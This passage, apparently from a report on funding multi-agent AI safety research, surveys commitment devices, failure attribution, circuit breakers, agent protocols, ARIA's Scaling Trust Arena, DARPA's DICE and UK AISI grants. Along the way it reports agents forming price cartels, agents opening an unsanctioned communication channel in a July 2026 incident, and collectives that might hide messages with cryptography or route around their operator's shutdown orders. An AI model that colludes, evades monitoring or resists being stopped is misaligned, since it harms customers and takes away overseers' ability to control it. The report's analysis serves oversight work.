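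An agent can make its promise credible by paying a deposit to a neutral party, which keeps the money if the agent breaks its word. It can also use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that transfers money automatically when certain conditions hold. The other side can read the program before agreeing. Chan and colleagues point out that smart contracts have trouble verifying facts outside the blockchain. For example, a smart contract can release a payment on a given date, but it can't check whether a builder has finished a roof without a reliable source of information.

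Schmidt Sciences also asks for research on delegating decisions to sub-agents whose code others can check. Each manufacturer could hand its decision to a short program that shares the data if the other side's program is identical and otherwise refuses. If both submit this program, both share, and neither can back out. The method is fragile because a one-character difference would make both programs refuse. It also doesn't work directly on an agent built on a language model, because nobody can be sure what the agent will do by reading its billions of parameters. ARIA's Scaling Trust programme is exploring cryptographic tools for agent contracts.

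The same devices can support a cartel. In the earlier pricing example, high prices lasted only if δ, the weight that sellers gave to next month's money, was at least 0.6. Suppose that each seller also pays a deposit D and loses it by undercutting. High prices are then worth keeping when

20δ/(1 − δ) + D ≥ 30.

A deposit of 10 lowers the required δ from 0.6 to 0.5. With a deposit of 30, even a seller who cares nothing about the future keeps the price up. A commitment device might therefore enable collusion even among the short-sighted agents that Keppo and colleagues tested.

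Threats also become more credible. Suppose an agent threatens to post a hundred false reviews of a hotel unless the hotel pays it. The hotel might reasonably ignore the threat, since posting the reviews after a refusal would take effort and gain the agent nothing. But if the agent can prove that it has bound itself to post them, the hotel has a much stronger reason to pay.

No simple technical test separates good commitments from bad ones, because a supply contract and a price-fixing agreement can have the same form. Designers could limit how much money an agent can commit, set an expiry date or let outsiders read the terms, but each of these measures has drawbacks. Public terms would help a competition authority find cartels but would reveal business secrets to rivals. A cooling-off period would protect a user whose agent had misunderstood an instruction, but it would weaken every promise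 the agent made.

A two-year project could give agents in the same simulated market several commitment devices and count the useful agreements, cartels and successful threats that followed from each. The results could help marketplaces choose which devices to offer and help competition authorities decide which to investigate first.

### Tracing one failed purchase

Suppose a school tells its agent to buy 30 laptop chargers of at least 65 watts. The school's agent passes the request to a purchasing service's agent, which shortens it to "30 laptop chargers" and forwards it to a retailer's agent. The retailer's agent chooses the cheapest model, which supplies only 45 watts, and returns a confirmation with the model number. The school's agent approves the order without looking up the number. A wholesaler's agent then ships exactly what the retailer ordered, and the school receives chargers that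 are too weak for its laptops.

The school can see that its agent asked for 65 watts and approved a 45-watt model. It can't see where the requirement disappeared. To find out, an investigator would need records from all four owners:

| Owner | Records needed | Questions they would settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School | The original instruction, the request and the approved confirmation | Did the agent pass on the wattage, and did it check the model number? |
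| Purchasing service | The messages received and sent, and the agent's standing instructions | Did the agent drop the wattage, and had the company told it to shorten requests? |
| Retailer | The message received, the agent's standing instructions and its search of the stock list | Could the agent have known about the wattage? |
| Wholesaler | The order received and the shipping record | Did the warehouse send the right item? |

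The investigator would also need a shared order number and reliable times to fit the four sets of records together.

Even with perfect records, which agent caused a failure depends on the definition of a cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looks for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Here that is the purchasing service's shortened message. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes account of each agent's role, so if a later agent had the job of catching the mistake, it attributes the failure to the step where that agent failed to catch it. Under this definition, the school's own agent is responsible if the school had told it to check orders. Engineers can choose whichever definition helps them fix the system, but for a court or insurer the choice would affect who pays.

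### How well attribution works

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems in the Who&When dataset. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. This took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then had language models, mainly GPT-4o, label the same logs. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time. A different method was best for finding the step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time.

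More recent methods are much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps drew on information from earlier ones, then to trace how suspicious steps affected the result. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards through the handoffs between agents, so the model has less to read.

| Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
| --- | --- | --- |
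| Zhang and colleagues, Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues, longer logs (156 steps on average) | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. For example, Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each task on Who&When but not on the longer logs, which may explain part of the drop. But better models alone don't account for the progress since 2025. GLM-5.2, a recent model, found the right step in 17.9% of cases when Deng and colleagues gave it the whole log at once, and in 52.7% when they used their method. This suggests that research on methods is worth funding.

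Deng and colleagues report even higher scores, 85.4% for the agent and 80.3% for the step, on part of a newer dataset called Who&When Pro. Its creators made 12,326 failed runs by inserting errors into successful ones, according to *ReCast* (2026). These scores may be too optimistic because inserted errors can leave clues. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that, for two of the systems in the dataset, a simple word-based program could identify 95% to 100% of the faulty steps from each step's reasoning alone. They also found that general-purpose models mostly didn't rely on one such clue, the point where the agent's reasoning stopped. Deng and colleagues' method may be good, but its scores on Who&When Pro are weak evidence that it would work as well on natural failures.

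The results from Chen and colleagues matter most for agents with different owners. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the agents' inputs and configuration and left only the outputs. The school is in a similar position, since it sees some of what other companies' agents send but not their instructions or the messages they received. Its position may be worse, because all these experiments used logs of the whole system, while the school lacks some of the outputs.

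A method that picks the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases can help an engineer decide where to look, but it is a poor basis for making someone pay. Zhang and colleagues found that their methods were unreliable on individual cases but correctly identified the agent most often at fault across many failures in one system. A marketplace could use such combined results to decide which supplier's agent to inspect.

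The most useful two-year project might be a dataset of failures for which several owners each hold some of the records. At 27 minutes each, labelling 1,000 failures would take about 460 hours, and longer chains would take more. Researchers could then measure how much accuracy improves as each owner releases another type of record. Insurers, marketplaces and accident investigators could use the results to demand only the records that help, which would make companies more willing to share them. The joint call also invites work on detecting hidden coordination between agents.

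### Slowing or stopping a population

Attribution usually comes after the damage. To reduce damage while it is happening, Schmidt Sciences suggests limits on how often agents can act, automatic halts, and changes to the information and incentives agents face.

The earlier cascade example shows how a rate limit could work. Suppose a compromised agent sends two malicious messages an hour, each message succeeds with probability 0.15, and operators disconnect the agent after four hours. The agent compromises 2 × 4 × 0.15 = 1.2 others on average, so the attack can spread. A limit of one message an hour halves this to 0.6, which reduces the expected total to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents. But if nobody disconnects compromised agents, the limit only delays the spread. An attacker can also evade a per-agent limit by using more agents, so a platform may need identity binding to apply the limit to each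 owner.

Agents sometimes cause problems by acting at the same moment. If 1,000 agents reorder stock on the hour, a supplier receives 1,000 orders at once. If each agent instead orders at a random time within the hour, the supplier receives about 17 orders a minute.

Automatic halts resemble trading halts on stock exchanges. Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents, so that a service could cut off agents during an attack without cutting off people. They warn that agents may soon be able to use websites designed for people, which would give them less reason to use a separate channel. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated through a system meant for installing software, so a halt on their official channels would not have stopped them.

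False alarms are another difficulty. An alarm that checks a market every minute and is wrong once in 100,000 checks would still halt the market about five times a year. A halt may also interrupt a transaction after one agent has paid and before the other has delivered. Rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, would help in some of these cases. But they can't undo physical harm, and owners might supervise their agents less carefully if they knew someone else would reverse the mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest that owners could pay insurance premiums for access to rollbacks.

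Changing incentives may avoid the need for a halt. A platform could counter the first-offer bias seen in Microsoft's simulated marketplace by collecting offers for a minute and presenting them in random order, which would remove most of the reward for speed. It could also delay publishing rivals' past prices, since agents with less price data colluded less in experiments by Keppo and colleagues. But honest buyers also use price data, so researchers would need to measure whether the delay helps them overall.

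Within two years, a team with access to a testbed could run the same attacks and price wars with each measure switched on and off, then publish how much harm each measure prevented and how much ordinary trade it blocked. Platform operators could apply the results directly, and regulators could use them to judge whether a platform's emergency plan is likely to work.

### Protocols that are hard to replace

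Many of these measures depend on the protocols that agents use to communicate. One is A2A, an agent-to-agent protocol that Google introduced with several large companies as partners. Schmidt Sciences warns that such protocols tend to be designed more for usefulness than for security. They also spread by network effects, because a protocol becomes more valuable to each company as more companies use it.

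Network effects can keep a worse protocol in place. For example, 1,000 companies might use one protocol, with each gaining $1 a year from every other company it can reach. A safer protocol would be worth an extra $200 a year to each of them. They would all gain if they all switched, but a company that switched alone would lose $999 a year in connections to gain $200. Switching becomes profitable for a company only once 400 others have switched. A company could run both protocols at once, but it would remain exposed to attacks through the old one.

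The internet has already had this problem with the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send traffic. The original protocol has no way to verify what networks claim. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally brought it down worldwide. Chan and colleagues report that networks have nevertheless been slow to adopt a verifiable version.

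The funders of the joint call chose to test and strengthen existing protocols because they think replacing entrenched ones is less likely to succeed. HTTPS, the secure version of the protocol that web browsers use, supports their view. It added security to an existing system and gradually became the norm without a central authority enforcing it, partly because the makers of browsers and search engines pushed for it.

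There is still a case for new designs, because some weaknesses are too basic to patch without changing how every participant works. The companies that control a protocol may also design it for their own benefit, for example by making it hard for agents to block advertising. Agents may be able to change protocols more easily than people can. Chan and colleagues describe a system in which language-model agents use ordinary language to negotiate which structured format to use next. If this works reliably between companies, a safer protocol could spread without everyone having to switch at once.

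Most of a small fund is probably better spent on strengthening existing protocols, since companies can adopt the results immediately. In two years, a project could attack A2A under realistic conditions, report the weaknesses to its developers and build an optional extension for agent IDs that standards organisations could then adopt. A smaller grant could fund tests of whether agents from different companies can negotiate a move to a new protocol without an attacker tricking them into a less secure one.

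## Agency programmes: Scaling Trust in the UK and DICE in the US

Scaling Trust is a British programme, run by ARIA and backed by nearly £50 million, to build tools that let AI agents deal with agents they have no reason to trust. DICE (Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence) is an American military programme, run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), to organise as many as 100,000 agents without a central planner. Both are ARPA-style programmes, a term that comes from DARPA's name when the US government founded it in 1958.

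Both programmes fund work that could prevent some of the failures described so far, such as attacks that spread from agent to agent. The same work would let larger groups of agents do more without people, so a funder that wants to reduce risk has to decide whether preventing those failures is worth the added autonomy.

### ARIA's bet on coordination

*Scaling Trust* (2026), the second version of ARIA's programme thesis, names three things that agents need to represent people well: enough intelligence for the job, alignment with what their users want, and a way to coordinate with agents that have competing aims and private information. AI companies already work on intelligence and alignment, so ARIA chose to focus on coordination. It is betting that researchers can make progress on coordination even while agents are still "stupid" and "misaligned".

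A house buyer doesn't need an honest seller if a solicitor holds the money until the deeds change hands. ARIA wants technology to provide this kind of protection and has two types in mind. Programmable cryptography lets computers calculate with data that stays encrypted, or prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data. Secure hardware protects data inside a chip while a program uses it, and the chip can prove which program it ran. ARIA considers secure hardware practical today but less secure than programmable cryptography, which is still too slow for many uses. It therefore suggests hardware for low-stakes dealings and cryptography for high-stakes ones that are simple enough or can tolerate the delay.

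ARIA calls the resulting agreements "contracts", in a broader sense than the legal one. For example, a lender could prove that it had deleted an applicant's financial history after making its decision. A delivery van's agent could pay residents' agents a few pence for driving down their street, a payment too small to be worth a person's time to negotiate.

### How two clinics might share data

ARIA divides an agent's job into four steps: gather the user's requirements, negotiate with the other side, choose and run a security protocol, and report back. Suppose one clinic, Northside, prescribes a new drug, and another, Southside, treats liver disease. Northside wants to know how many of its patients on the drug have gone to Southside with liver damage, but neither clinic may show the other its patient list.

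Northside's manager tells an agent to find out whether patients are getting ill and to keep everything confidential. The agent has to turn this vague request into exact rules, which ARIA calls a security policy, while asking as few questions as possible. It might settle on three rules: Southside learns no names, Northside receives only a total, and the total stays hidden if it is below 10, because a small total could identify individuals.

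The agents then negotiate. Southside's agent might propose that its own clinic also see the total and that any total below 20 be hidden. Northside's agent can accept both conditions. Negotiating also exposes each agent to manipulation by the other, so ARIA wants guardrails that stop an agent from being persuaded to abandon its policy.

Next, the agents need a protocol that carries out the agreed policy. There is a well-known way to count the patients on both lists. Northside sends H(x)ᵃ for each patient, where H(x) is a number computed from the patient's health record number and a is a secret that only Northside knows. (The clinics use a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work back to a.) Southside raises each value to its own secret power b, shuffles the results and returns them. It also sends H(y)ᵇ for each of its own patients, and Northside raises those to the power a. Since

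(H(x)ᵃ)ᵇ = (H(x)ᵇ)ᵃ,

a patient on both lists produces the same final number twice. Northside can count the matches, but the shuffling stops it from telling which of its patients they are.

But an agent that chose this protocol would break the policy, because Northside would see the total even if it were 3. The agents need a protocol that checks the total against 20 before revealing it. They could use a slower, more general cryptographic method, or send both lists to secure hardware that returns either the total or nothing.

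ARIA describes four levels of skill at this step. A Level 1 agent advises a person who makes the security decisions. A Level 2 agent plans the work itself and chooses from known protocols. A Level 3 agent designs and builds complex protocols, and a Level 4 agent invents new cryptography. In November 2025, ARIA judged that AI had reached Level 1 and planned to concentrate on Levels 2 and 4. That judgement is almost a year old and probably out of date.

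Finally, the agent reports that 43 patients appear on both lists and provides evidence that the agreed protocol ran correctly. ARIA expects agents to set up such an exchange in seconds rather than days, which would help small clinics that cannot afford lawyers and cryptographers.

The example also shows a weakness in the bet. Suppose Northside wants to find out whether one particular patient has liver damage. It could submit a list of that patient and 19 people whom it already knows Southside has treated for liver damage. If the answer is 20, the patient has liver damage, and if no answer comes back, Southside has never treated the patient for it. A private diagnosis leaks even though the cryptography works and both agents obey the policy. Southside's agent could prevent this only by understanding what the policy was for, which takes intelligence and alignment.

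Protocols also bind only the agents that use them. A secure messaging protocol would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July 2026, because they had found their own channel. The separation is most convincing when people write the policies and agents choose from a short list of protocols that experts have checked, and less so at Level 4, where the agent would have to be trustworthy enough to invent the protection.

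### The tracks and the changing thesis

The programme has three tracks: the Arena, tools and fundamental research. ARIA budgeted £49.8 million for the programme, including about £10 million (about a fifth) to build and run the Arena for three years, according to its call for contractors, *Request for Proposal* (2026). Funding for tools and research is open on a rolling basis, according to ARIA's programme page, *Scaling Trust*.

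The tools track pays teams to build open-source agents that anyone can enter in the Arena and improve. It also funds components that each handle one step, mostly negotiating or choosing a protocol. ARIA wants to compare several approaches, including agents restricted to a list of approved protocols, agents that use software to check mathematical proofs, and agents trained on examples. It will send engineers to help organisations adopt the tools and will support teams that want to start companies.

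The research track covers three areas and reserves money for good ideas that fit none of them:

- Formal AI security: definitions precise enough for researchers to prove that an agent is secure under stated assumptions, for example against malicious instructions.
- Physical security: ways for an agent to check that a sensor reading is authentic or that a factory carried out a process as it claimed.
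- Generative security: the theory of how agents could design and verify their own protocols.

An ARPA-style director can change course quickly, and the programme has already done so. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* of November 2025, the first version of the thesis, made "agentic game theory" one of three research pillars. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do. By February 2026, ARIA had moved agentic game theory to an appendix and made generative security a pillar instead.

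Dropping the pillar probably removed more capability research than safety research. ARIA had mostly planned to look for fast ways to compute near-optimal strategies, much as AlphaFold quickly predicts the shapes of proteins. Such a tool would help an agent win negotiations, and it might help a cartel as much as a competition authority. ARIA itself asked whether building or releasing one would be dangerous. The decision also left some questions neglected, since price wars, threats and collusion are all problems in game theory, but some of those questions now fall under the joint call that ARIA co-funds.

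ARIA also dropped its list of things it did not expect to fund, which had included agent identity, commitment devices, communication channels and regulation. It said its calls for proposals would cover exclusions from then on. Some work on commitments now seems to be in scope, because in the second version ARIA asks for contracting languages and for theory on when binding promises make better outcomes possible. Agent identity has no clear place in either version, so another funder would need to pay for most of that work.

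ARIA also changed its definition of success. In November, its main measure was whether agents could coordinate at least as well as humans on some tasks among parties who don't trust one another. In February, it listed real-world demonstrations, confidence in the tools, and adoption by industry. Adoption is easier to observe, but companies may adopt a tool because it is convenient, so adoption is weak evidence that agents became safer.

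The emphasis on adoption also makes public funding harder to justify. ARIA funds only what is unlikely to happen without it, yet it points out that TikTok, Google, Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI already invest in the underlying technologies. These companies will probably build many useful security tools anyway. They are less likely to pay for theory that helps everyone or for a neutral place to test rival products, which ARIA argues no single AI laboratory could run. On this reasoning, the Arena and the research track are better uses of public money than helping companies get started.

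### The Arena

ARIA plans to open the Arena, a physical space in the UK where AI agents run organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines, and sell real products and services. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while red teams will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA is building the Arena with BT6, Amodo Design, and Andon Labs, which created the Vending-Bench Arena test in which Claude agents formed cartels.

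In March 2026, ARIA proposed rules that would let anyone in the world take part. A team could download a benchmark to test one skill of its agent in isolation, or it could enter a challenge. In a challenge, agents from several teams interact, and each has a task and a security policy. ARIA would also enter its own agent and red team for comparison, and publish a ranking every quarter. It tentatively planned to share £250,000 a quarter among the active challenges and award a £1 million grand prize each season. If a season lasts a year, that comes to £2 million a year.

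In March, ARIA planned to run a first public version of the Arena between July and September 2026 and launch it fully in October. It would begin as a digital Arena, with robots and sensors added later. ARIA now expects the Arena to go live in early 2027 and has published an initial specification for comment. The delay might be because opening with a physical economy is more ambitious.

A physical economy has an advantage over most testbeds because real customers and machines do things that no programmer thought to simulate. It is also slow, expensive and hard to repeat. A space with a few dozen organisations could not reveal a cascade that starts only among thousands of agents. Researchers will also need the complete transcripts to tell whether the agents or a jammed machine caused a failure. ARIA intends to release these transcripts under a permissive licence.

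With a prize, a funder doesn't have to guess which team or method will succeed, and a student with a clever attack can beat a large company. But richer teams can buy more computing, so ARIA plans to give smaller teams credits, hardware and grants. Competitors also hide their methods while a prize is at stake, so ARIA will ask them to publish their code and models afterwards. Teams also build whatever the rules reward, which is a larger problem than the other two.

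### What the scoring rule rewards

ARIA proposes to score each agent on utility (how well it completes its task) and security (how well it respects its policy). Both scores are needed because an agent can avoid leaks by never communicating with anyone, which makes it useless, and an agent that does whatever it's asked may complete every task but give away all its user's secrets.

Consider two invented agents. The bold agent completes 90% of its tasks and breaches its policy in 20% of them. The cautious agent completes 70% and breaches its policy in 2%. Which one wins depends on the scoring rule:

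| Rule, per 100 tasks | Bold agent | Cautious agent | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed tasks minus breaches | 70 | 68 | Bold |
| Tasks completed without a breach (if breaches are random) | 72 | 69 | Bold |
| Completed tasks minus 2 for each breach | 50 | 66 | Cautious |
| Completed tasks minus 10 for each breach | −110 | 50 | Cautious |
| Completed tasks, but only agents with breaches below 5% can win | Disqualified | 70 | Cautious |

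If each breach loses an agent k points, the bold agent scores 90 − 20k and the cautious one 70 − 2k. The cautious agent wins when k is above 20/18, or about 1.1. The bold agent therefore wins only if a breach is treated as hardly worse than an unfinished task, which might be fair when an agent reveals a sandwich order but not when it reveals a diagnosis.

The rule also affects what teams do between rounds. Suppose a change to an agent would make it complete ten more tasks but also cause nine more breaches. Under the first rule, the change adds one point, so a team that wants the prize should make it. If the rule deducts ten points for each breach, the same change lowers the score by 80 points.

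ARIA wants to plot utility and security on one chart, which is a good approach because a single score would hide the choice of how to weigh them. Neither of the two invented agents beats the other on both measures, so the chart alone wouldn't show which is better. To award a grand prize, the judges would still have to decide how bad a breach is. ARIA could instead award separate prizes at several limits, for example one for the most useful agent with breaches below 1% and another for the most useful with breaches below 0.1%.

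Testing whether an agent meets a low limit on policy breaches takes many trials. An agent that breaches its policy in 2% of sessions has a 36% chance of completing 50 sessions without a breach. ARIA says it may repeat challenges to get statistically significant results. The breach rate also depends on who is attacking, so an agent that the best red teams did not attack may look safer than it is.

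A more serious problem is that a cartel could score well on both measures. If two agents that run rival shops in the Arena raise their prices together, each makes more profit and neither leaks any data. Neither agent's score counts the customers' losses. ARIA hasn't settled the scoring, so it could still add a measure of how the whole economy is doing. For instance, it could compare prices with the shops' costs, which it would know, and deduct points from every agent in a market where the gap grows without good reason.

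### ARIA's own list of dangers

ARIA acknowledges that its programme might do harm. Agents that learn cryptography might collude against humans. Better ways to verify events in the physical world could also make surveillance easier. Early versions of the tools may leak information, and the tools may increase inequality if only rich people can afford the computing. ARIA also notes that some researchers think AI should give advice but never act. It responds that agents are coming anyway and will need secure infrastructure.

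The planned safeguards include a board drawn from universities, industry and civil society to rule on changes to the challenges. Results would become public after 60 days by default, but researchers could hold back details of a vulnerability until someone fixes it. ARIA would keep a register of incidents, pay for reports of weaknesses, ban uses that could lead to surveillance, and forbid agents in the Arena from using biometric data to draw conclusions about people. The contractor also has to plan for agents that might attack the Arena itself by breaking out of their restricted environment or stealing other teams' code.

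The board's authority is not entirely clear. In the February thesis, it would "adjudicate" rule changes. In the March call, ARIA described a Safety Oversight Committee that can give independent opinions, including on challenges that might produce dangerous abilities. ARIA remains responsible for choosing the challenges. A committee that can only advise may still be useful if it publishes its advice, because ARIA would then have to explain any decision to proceed against that advice.

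None of these measures deals directly with collusion. METR was able to reconstruct much of the July incident because the agents wrote their messages and reasoning in ordinary language. If agents could use strong cryptography as easily as they use English, investigators might have nothing they could read. ARIA lists the ability to hide communication from oversight among the advantages that agents have over people. Studying this ability in order to detect it makes sense, but publishing a tool that provides it would be much riskier. ARIA says that safety concerns will limit what it makes open source, and tools of this kind would be a good place to apply that limit.

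### DICE and its technical areas

Most teams of AI agents today have an orchestrator, a central agent or program that assigns tasks and collects the results. If the orchestrator fails, so does the team, and an attacker who takes it over controls the whole team. The orchestrator also limits the team's size, because one AI model can keep track of only so much information. DARPA instead wants agents that organise themselves and work out the details of a mission set by a person. Its solicitation, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), describes the aim as a collective that can carry out long missions in contested environments "while remaining under control".

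DARPA divides DICE into three technical areas: coordination, control and testing. One possible approach to coordination is an auction. Suppose the mission is to restore water to a town after an earthquake. An agent that flies a survey drone offers to map the damaged pipes and passes the rest of the mission to its neighbours. An agent that can't help forwards the mission. Another offers to plan the repairs, and so on until agents have claimed every task. If the survey agent fails, the others auction only its task again instead of replanning the whole mission.

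Control means keeping each agent in its role for a long time without making it so rigid that it stops having useful ideas. Researchers with access to the inside of a model can calculate a "role vector", which is the difference between its internal activity when it answers in a role and when it answers without one. Adding this vector while the model runs pulls the agent towards its role. This is impossible with closed models, because their owners don't reveal the models' internal activity. For those, DARPA suggests editing the agent's memory, limiting its tools, or designing incentives that reward good behaviour.

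The testing teams build a simulated world and the agents in it. These teams cannot also work on coordination or control, so no team evaluates its own work. DARPA asks for scenarios that bring out collusion as well as cooperation and competition, and for a reputation system that can isolate agents that mislead the others. A two-year grant under the joint call could hardly pay for experiments on this scale.

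DARPA is motivated partly by the concern that groups of agents drift when left alone. *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, the programme manager's slides for potential bidders (Jha, 2026), supports this with 14 days of data on more than 100,000 agents from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The evidence is thin, because 56.4% of the posts drew no interaction and one analysis classified 54.8% of active agents as influenced by humans and only 15.3% as autonomous. Drift may well be a real problem, but these data can't show how an independent group of agents behaves.

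### Phases, targets and budget

The programme lasts 36 months, and DARPA told bidders to budget for a start in February 2027. Jha gives these provisional targets:

| | Phase 1 (9 months) | Phase 2 (15 months) | Phase 3 (12 months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Focus | Decentralisation | Resistance to attack | Scale |
| Agents | 500 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Messages between agents | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
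| Agents that fail or turn hostile | 20%, without malice | 20%, with malice | 33% |
| Growth in messages needed to recover, for n agents | n² | n log n | n |
| Reasoning steps for which an agent stays in role | 1,000 | 1,000 under attack | 10,000 under attack |

The row on recovery matters most at large scale. With 100,000 agents, n² is 10 billion, so a method that scales with n² rather than n could work well for a small team but be unworkable for a large one.

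In Phase 1 of DICE, the new systems compete against a good system with an orchestrator, which tests DARPA's central assumption before the programme is half over. In Phases 2 and 3 they compete against each other, and a contest in month 23 decides which teams continue. DARPA is following the ARPA model, with the conditions for stopping written in advance. ARIA keeps more discretion, because its Arena contract runs for a year at a time and ARIA can add or drop challenges every quarter. This makes it easier to respond when the technology changes halfway through, although failure is harder to hide under DARPA's method.

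The 33% target is close to a theoretical limit. A classic result from distributed computing shows that a group whose members cannot sign their messages can reliably agree only if fewer than a third of them are dishonest. But copies of one model can fail together, so if 40% of a collective runs on the same model, an attacker with one message that fools it can compromise more than a third of the agents at once. DARPA wants collectives to mix agents from different suppliers, which helps only if no supplier has too large a share and the same messages don't fool several models.

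The evaluators will simulate a takeover by telling some agents to behave as if they had failed, been compromised or gone rogue. This is a sensible way to test recovery, but the tests won't show how often real attacks would succeed, because the evaluators decide how many agents turn hostile.

The targets also allow an average of only ten messages per agent in every phase. Agents in the July incident averaged roughly 58 messages and files each. DARPA wants little communication because links may fail in a war. But a test with so few messages could miss group behaviour that develops in longer exchanges, such as the recruitment of volunteers on the agents' message board.

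DARPA has not published a budget for DICE. It told a bidder who asked about the size of the funding that details "will not be made available" (*Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) Questions and Answers (Q&As)*, 2026). Without a budget, outsiders can check whether the programme meets its targets but not whether the results were worth the money. DARPA expects teams to publish most of their research and code, and it plans to release the simulated world to the public. However, some teams will need its permission to publish, and it will keep some of the Phase 3 scenarios restricted.

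Developing and deploying real autonomous systems is outside the programme's scope, according to DARPA's *DICE* page. Teams will work only in simulation. But reviewers also judge whether a bidder can put its results to use in ways that strengthen US defence. Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* (2026) reports that the research may feed ideas to the Pentagon's lead office for drone warfare, whose budget would rise from $226 million to $54 billion under the 2027 spending proposal. If the research does reach that office, the limit on scope will affect who deploys it more than whether it is deployed.

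### Research that makes agents safer and more capable

Neither Scaling Trust nor DICE could adopt the joint call's rule against work that mainly makes agents more capable, because new capabilities are part of their purpose. ARIA wants agents to make agreements that were previously impossible, and DARPA wants a military advantage.

DARPA requires teams to propose work on coordination and control together, and says it is highly unlikely to fund only one of them. This prevents a team from building a huge collective of agents and leaving someone else to work out how to restrain it. Better control also directly increases capability, since agents that stay in their roles for longer can carry out longer plans. However, DARPA defines control as loyalty to the mission and to the commander's intent, so a collective could meet that definition perfectly and still be very dangerous to everyone else.

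ARIA relies on the Arena's scoring to encourage security. If the penalty for insecure agents is large enough, teams can win only by making their agents more secure as they make them more useful. This approach is more flexible than DARPA's rule and can reach teams that receive no grant. But it protects only against harms that the score includes, and the example of the shops that raise their prices together shows how easily a harm can be left out.

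In both programmes, a property that protects some people can endanger others. Contracts that hide a patient's data from a platform can also hide a price-fixing agreement from a regulator. A collective that keeps working after losing a third of its agents can survive an enemy attack, but it might also survive its own operator's attempt to switch it off. If the operator corrected a few hundred agents, the others might treat them as compromised and work around them. DARPA says that people must stay in control, but Jha's provisional targets include no measure of how quickly the collective stops when ordered to.

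DARPA could add a test of whether agents obey a stop order at little cost. The evaluators would give an authorised stop order to ten agents out of 5,000, then count how many messages pass before all 5,000 stop. They would repeat the test with a fifth of the agents hostile, and send forged stop orders, which the agents should ignore. A system would lose points for taking hours to obey a genuine order, even if it recovers quickly from damage. ARIA could run a similar test on its contracts, checking whether an investigator with a court order can find out what two agents agreed.

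Supporters of both programmes can argue that somebody will build these capabilities anyway, so it is better for a public agency to build them carefully and publish the results. This argument is fairly strong for cryptographic contracts, in which large companies already invest. It is weaker for DICE. Jha describes industry as focused on teams with a central orchestrator. That is a good reason for DARPA to fund the alternative, but it is also a reason to think that large leaderless collectives would arrive later without DARPA's money. A funder bears more responsibility for what its research makes possible when companies are less likely to do that research.

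## Government AI institutes: grants, testing and commissioned studies

ARIA and DARPA mainly pay other people to do research. A government AI institute also employs its own scientists, who can test AI models before companies release them and advise ministers on the results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests models, advises ministers and gives grants. According to *Our Research Agenda*, AISI's purpose is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

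### From a test to a grant

Suppose AISI tests an unreleased model and finds that 20 copies of it will drop their own tasks to help one copy with an attack. AISI can warn the developer before release, advise ministers to keep the model out of public services for now, and pay a university to find out why the copies behave this way. A grant agency without access to the model would probably learn of the problem only after an incident.

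The forum post *UK AISI's Alignment Team* describes how AISI staff also sketch safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and look for gaps in them. They then try to turn each gap into a well-defined problem for an existing field. For example, a safety case for a multi-agent system might argue that an attack can't spread because each agent resists 90% of malicious messages. The earlier cascade example shows that this doesn't follow, because the spread also depends on how many other agents each one contacts. A grant could fund research on that gap.

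Early testing requires access to models, which testers can lose quickly. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026) reported that in September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American testers had examined them. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain had since worked with the White House to retain its access. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that AISI has resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

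An institute could put unreleased models from rival developers in the same testbed and see whether they collude, fight or pass on malicious messages. Companies already give models to AISI, but few would give an unreleased one to a competitor, so a developer probably couldn't run this experiment.

### AISI's grant schemes

AISI has run at least three grant schemes. The Systemic Safety Grants, with a planned budget of £8.5 million, fund research on protecting the services and infrastructure that use AI. The Challenge Fund offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The largest of the three is the Alignment Project, where "alignment" means making AI systems act as people intend.

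The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million in funding and a limit of £1 million per project, according to CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation and project partner. Universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered up to £5 million of cloud computing in addition to the cash funding. AISI's own researchers advise the teams.

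By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and AISI had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in 8 countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If those projects use the whole fund, the average grant would be £450,000.

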